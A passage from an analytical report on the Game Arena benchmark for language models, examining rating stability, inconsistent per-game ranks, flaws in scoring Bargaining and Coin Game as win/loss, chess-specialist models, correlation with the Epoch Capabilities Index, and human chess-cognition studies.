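Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356), GPT-6 Astra (313) and GPT-5.5 (284). GPT-6 Luna came last with 78. The margin of error is about 7 points either way. According to these ratings, Carbon should beat Luna 88% of the time in an average game.

This ranking barely depends on how one combines the results from the games. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other methods, such as averaging each model's rank in every game. None reversed the order of more than 31 of the 741 pairs of models or moved any model more than five places. The top four stayed the same under five of the six methods, and also when any one of the ten games was left out.

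A stable average rating can still be a poor guide to how a model performs in individual games. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their rating assumes "one transitive latent strength can summarize performance across games". If that were true, each model would rank about the same in every game. The table shows the ranks of six models overall and in four of the games. Poker had 28 players and the other three games had 39 each.

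| Model | Overall | Chess | Dots and Boxes | Poker | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 39 | did not play | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 26 | 7 | 6 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 13 | 18 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17 | 6 | 21 | 28 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 | 38 | 23 | 12 | 24 |

Claude Opus 4.6 is second to last in chess but in the top half in poker, while Gemini 3.5 Flash is sixth in chess and last in poker. The strangest result is Gemini 4 Carbon's last place in Dots and Boxes, which can't be seen from its overall rating. It came first in six of its nine games and second in two others. In Dots and Boxes it also wrote more text per turn than any other model. A model that wins at Four in a Row and Lines of Action should be able to count boxes, so the cause may be a technical problem specific to this game.

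Two models can also get similar overall ratings by doing well in different games. In an earlier release with 23 models, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. Against each other, Opus 5 won 54 matches, drew 1 and lost 13 across checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action. Sol won all 8 of their chess matches, won at poker by 118 to 82, and won 8, drew 12 and lost 2 in Bargaining. Each model mostly did better in the games where it used more reasoning than the other. But the amount of reasoning doesn't explain every result, because Opus 5 used three times as much as Sol in Coin Game and only finished even.

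When a model's strength varies this much between games, its overall rating also depends on which opponents it faces. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and re-entering it with the same strength in each game but fewer matches against much weaker or stronger opponents. The top three models were then rated 61 to 71 points lower.

A model's rating also depends on the software that connects it to the games. Plomecka and colleagues updated this software for eight models, whose ratings then rose by 21 to 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, going from 46 to 147 points without any change to the model itself. The ratings of the 15 models whose software was not updated changed by at most 27 points.

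### A bargain scored as a contest

Bargaining is Game Arena's clearest example of a game that isn't zero-sum. Two models divide a set of books, hats and basketballs, and each has private values for the items. If they agree in time, each receives the value of its share; otherwise, both get nothing.

The overall rating doesn't use these values. According to an appendix, every match in every game counts as a loss, a draw or a win, worth 0, 1/2 or 1. Plomecka and colleagues don't state the rule for Bargaining, but the natural rule is that the model with the more valuable share wins.

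Under that rule, the deal worth 8 to A and 9 to B in this report's first example would count as a loss for A. Failing to agree would count as a draw, so A would score higher by refusing the deal and earning nothing than by accepting 8 units. A model that refused every offer would draw every match and finish near the middle of the table without earning anything. The rule also treats a 9–8 deal and a 9–1 deal as the same result. It discards how much each model earned and how much the two created together, which are the main things one would want to know about a negotiator. Twelve of the 22 matches between Opus 5 and Sol were draws, and the published record doesn't show whether the models split the value evenly or failed to reach a deal.

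Rating teams on Coin Game loses information in the same way. The two teams play on separate boards and can't affect each other, so each team's score is already an absolute measure, but the rating uses only which team scored more.

These choices make it possible to combine ten very different games and cause no problems in chess. But for Bargaining and Coin Game, each model's average score would better measure how well it achieves its goals.

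### Strong chess without general ability

A better chess player is not always more capable in general, so winning at chess does not require general intelligence. Deep Blue was an early example of this, and language models now provide new ones.

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (October 2026) introduced QUEEN, a model with 4 billion parameters. They connected a small language model to an existing chess network that played at a nearly superhuman level, and trained the connections on questions about chess positions. In each of seven further rounds, QUEEN analysed the positions its best candidate moves led to, another program merged these analyses into a single explanation, and they trained QUEEN on it.

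QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to that of the median grandmaster on the chess website Lichess (2730). Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, although Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that such models are about a thousand times larger than QUEEN. Each estimate comes from only 32 games, but QUEEN's lead of nearly 500 points over Gemini is too large to be luck.

Another general model was stronger at chess than either of those two. Game Arena rates Gemini 4 Carbon 333 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two rating scales are based on different pools of players, but if a point is worth roughly the same on both, Carbon would still be about 160 points behind QUEEN.

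Most of QUEEN's skill seems to come from the chess network. Bhaskar and colleagues trained an early version that received a written list of the pieces and their squares in place of the chess network. The share of puzzles in which it avoided a mistake on the first move fell from 74% to 10%, and it did no better in full games than a model that had lost all 32. QUEEN also explains chess ideas less well than it plays. Its explanations scored 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol's, though Sol was also the judge.

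Small models can also do well on chess puzzles without being able to do much else. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, May 2026) tested claims that language models trained on chess had come to understand the game. Tang trained KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model, only on positions and their best moves. Its best version found the right first move in 70% of puzzles across 20 themes. C1-4B, a model 160 times larger that writes out its reasoning, had scored 54% on a different sample of the same kinds of puzzle.

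C1-4B finds the first move in about half of all chess puzzles, but it lost all 32 of its full games in tests by Bhaskar and colleagues. This supports Tang's view that such puzzle scores come largely from pattern-matching. A model can evidently score this well without being able to play chess.

Tang also found that performance depended heavily on the details of training and testing. A version of KinGPT trained on positions from ordinary games solved only 2% of checkmate positions, and most of its moves were illegal. But it had only about 1/240 as much training data as the puzzle-trained versions, so the type of position may not be the only reason it did poorly. Another chess-trained model, ChessGPT, had reportedly improved from 27% to 71% on checkmate puzzles when the prompt included an evaluation of the position. In Tang's test, the same kind of hint raised its accuracy only from 28% to 31%.

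Specialists like these make a win weaker evidence of general ability. Suppose that 20 of 100 general-purpose models are highly capable, and that 16 of those 20 play chess well, as do 8 of the other 80. A good chess player then has a 16/24, or 67%, chance of being highly capable, compared with 20% for a model chosen at random. If we add 24 specialists that play well and can do nothing else, the chance falls to 16/48, or 33%. A win is therefore the strongest evidence of general ability when nobody trained the player for the game, which is why Schaul and colleagues insisted on unseen games.

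### Game results and benchmark results

One can test whether success in games indicates general ability in general-purpose models by comparing their game ratings with a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI compiles this index from benchmarks that include difficult mathematics problems. Of the 39 models in Game Arena, 15 also appear in a list of index scores that Epoch AI published in 2026.

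The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.69, where 1 means that they match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. They agree about which model is better in 80 of the 105 possible pairs. Game Arena's separate ratings for each game allow the same comparison one game at a time:

| Game | Rank correlation with the index |
|---|---|
| Dots and Boxes | 0.72 |
| Checkers | 0.70 |
| Four in a Row | 0.63 |
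| Lines of Action | 0.57 |
| Coin Game | 0.55 |
| Dark Hex | 0.52 |
| Bargaining | 0.50 |
| Word Association | 0.48 |
| Chess | 0.27 |
| Poker | 0.22 |
| All ten combined | 0.69 |

A single game has an average correlation of 0.52 with the index, so combining ten games predicts the index noticeably better than picking one at random, which supports testing many games. Chess and poker, perhaps the two most famous games in AI research, predicted it worst. If you knew which of two of these models wins at chess, you could correctly predict which scores higher on the index only 59% of the time.

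The two rankings differ mainly in how they place models from different developers. Each company's models are in a similar order on both, with a correlation of 0.9 for the five Claude models and 0.83 for the six OpenAI models, and the three Gemini models are in the same order. But all the Gemini models rank higher in Game Arena than on the index, while four of the five Claude models rank lower. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, is third of the 15 models on the index and tenth in Game Arena. Google may train its models more on games, or the benchmarks may favour skills that Anthropic concentrates on, but the ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

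The comparison has several other limits. With only 15 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9, and the differences between individual games may be mostly due to chance. Many index scores have overlapping margins of error. The models may have run with different settings in the two tests, since Epoch AI mostly used high levels of reasoning effort. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which produces some correlation even if games and benchmarks measure different abilities. The index is itself a collection of tests, so agreement with it doesn't prove general ability.

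The newest of the 15 models is Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, so the comparison leaves out the current leaders. Artificial Analysis, which rates models on work tasks, offers a partial check. It ranks Gemini 4 Carbon 14th with 1733 points. The scores for four Claude models are 1753 (Fable 5.2), 1742 (Sonnet 5.5), 1741 (Fable 5.1) and 1730 (Opus 5), and their differences from Carbon are within the margins of error of about 20 points. In Game Arena, Carbon leads the same four models by 68 to 241 points, so its lead in games apparently doesn't carry over to work tasks.

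### Chess skill and cognitive ability in people

Psychologists have studied the same question in human chess players. In 2016, Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The correlations with short-term memory, processing speed and general knowledge were almost the same.

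A correlation of 0.24 is real but small. Of two people from such a group, the better chess player will also be the better reasoner about 58% of the time, which is close to the 59% for language models. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the two figures measure different things in very different populations.

Chess skill correlated more strongly with fluid reasoning among young players (0.32) than among adults (0.11), and among players without an official rating (0.32) than among those with one (0.14). Practice is probably one reason. Beginners have to work most things out for themselves, so their results depend more on reasoning ability. Experienced players have learned thousands of typical positions, and differences in how much they have studied can outweigh differences in how well they reason. Rated players may also be more alike in reasoning ability, because people who find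 chess very hard tend to give it up, and this narrower range would lower the correlation.
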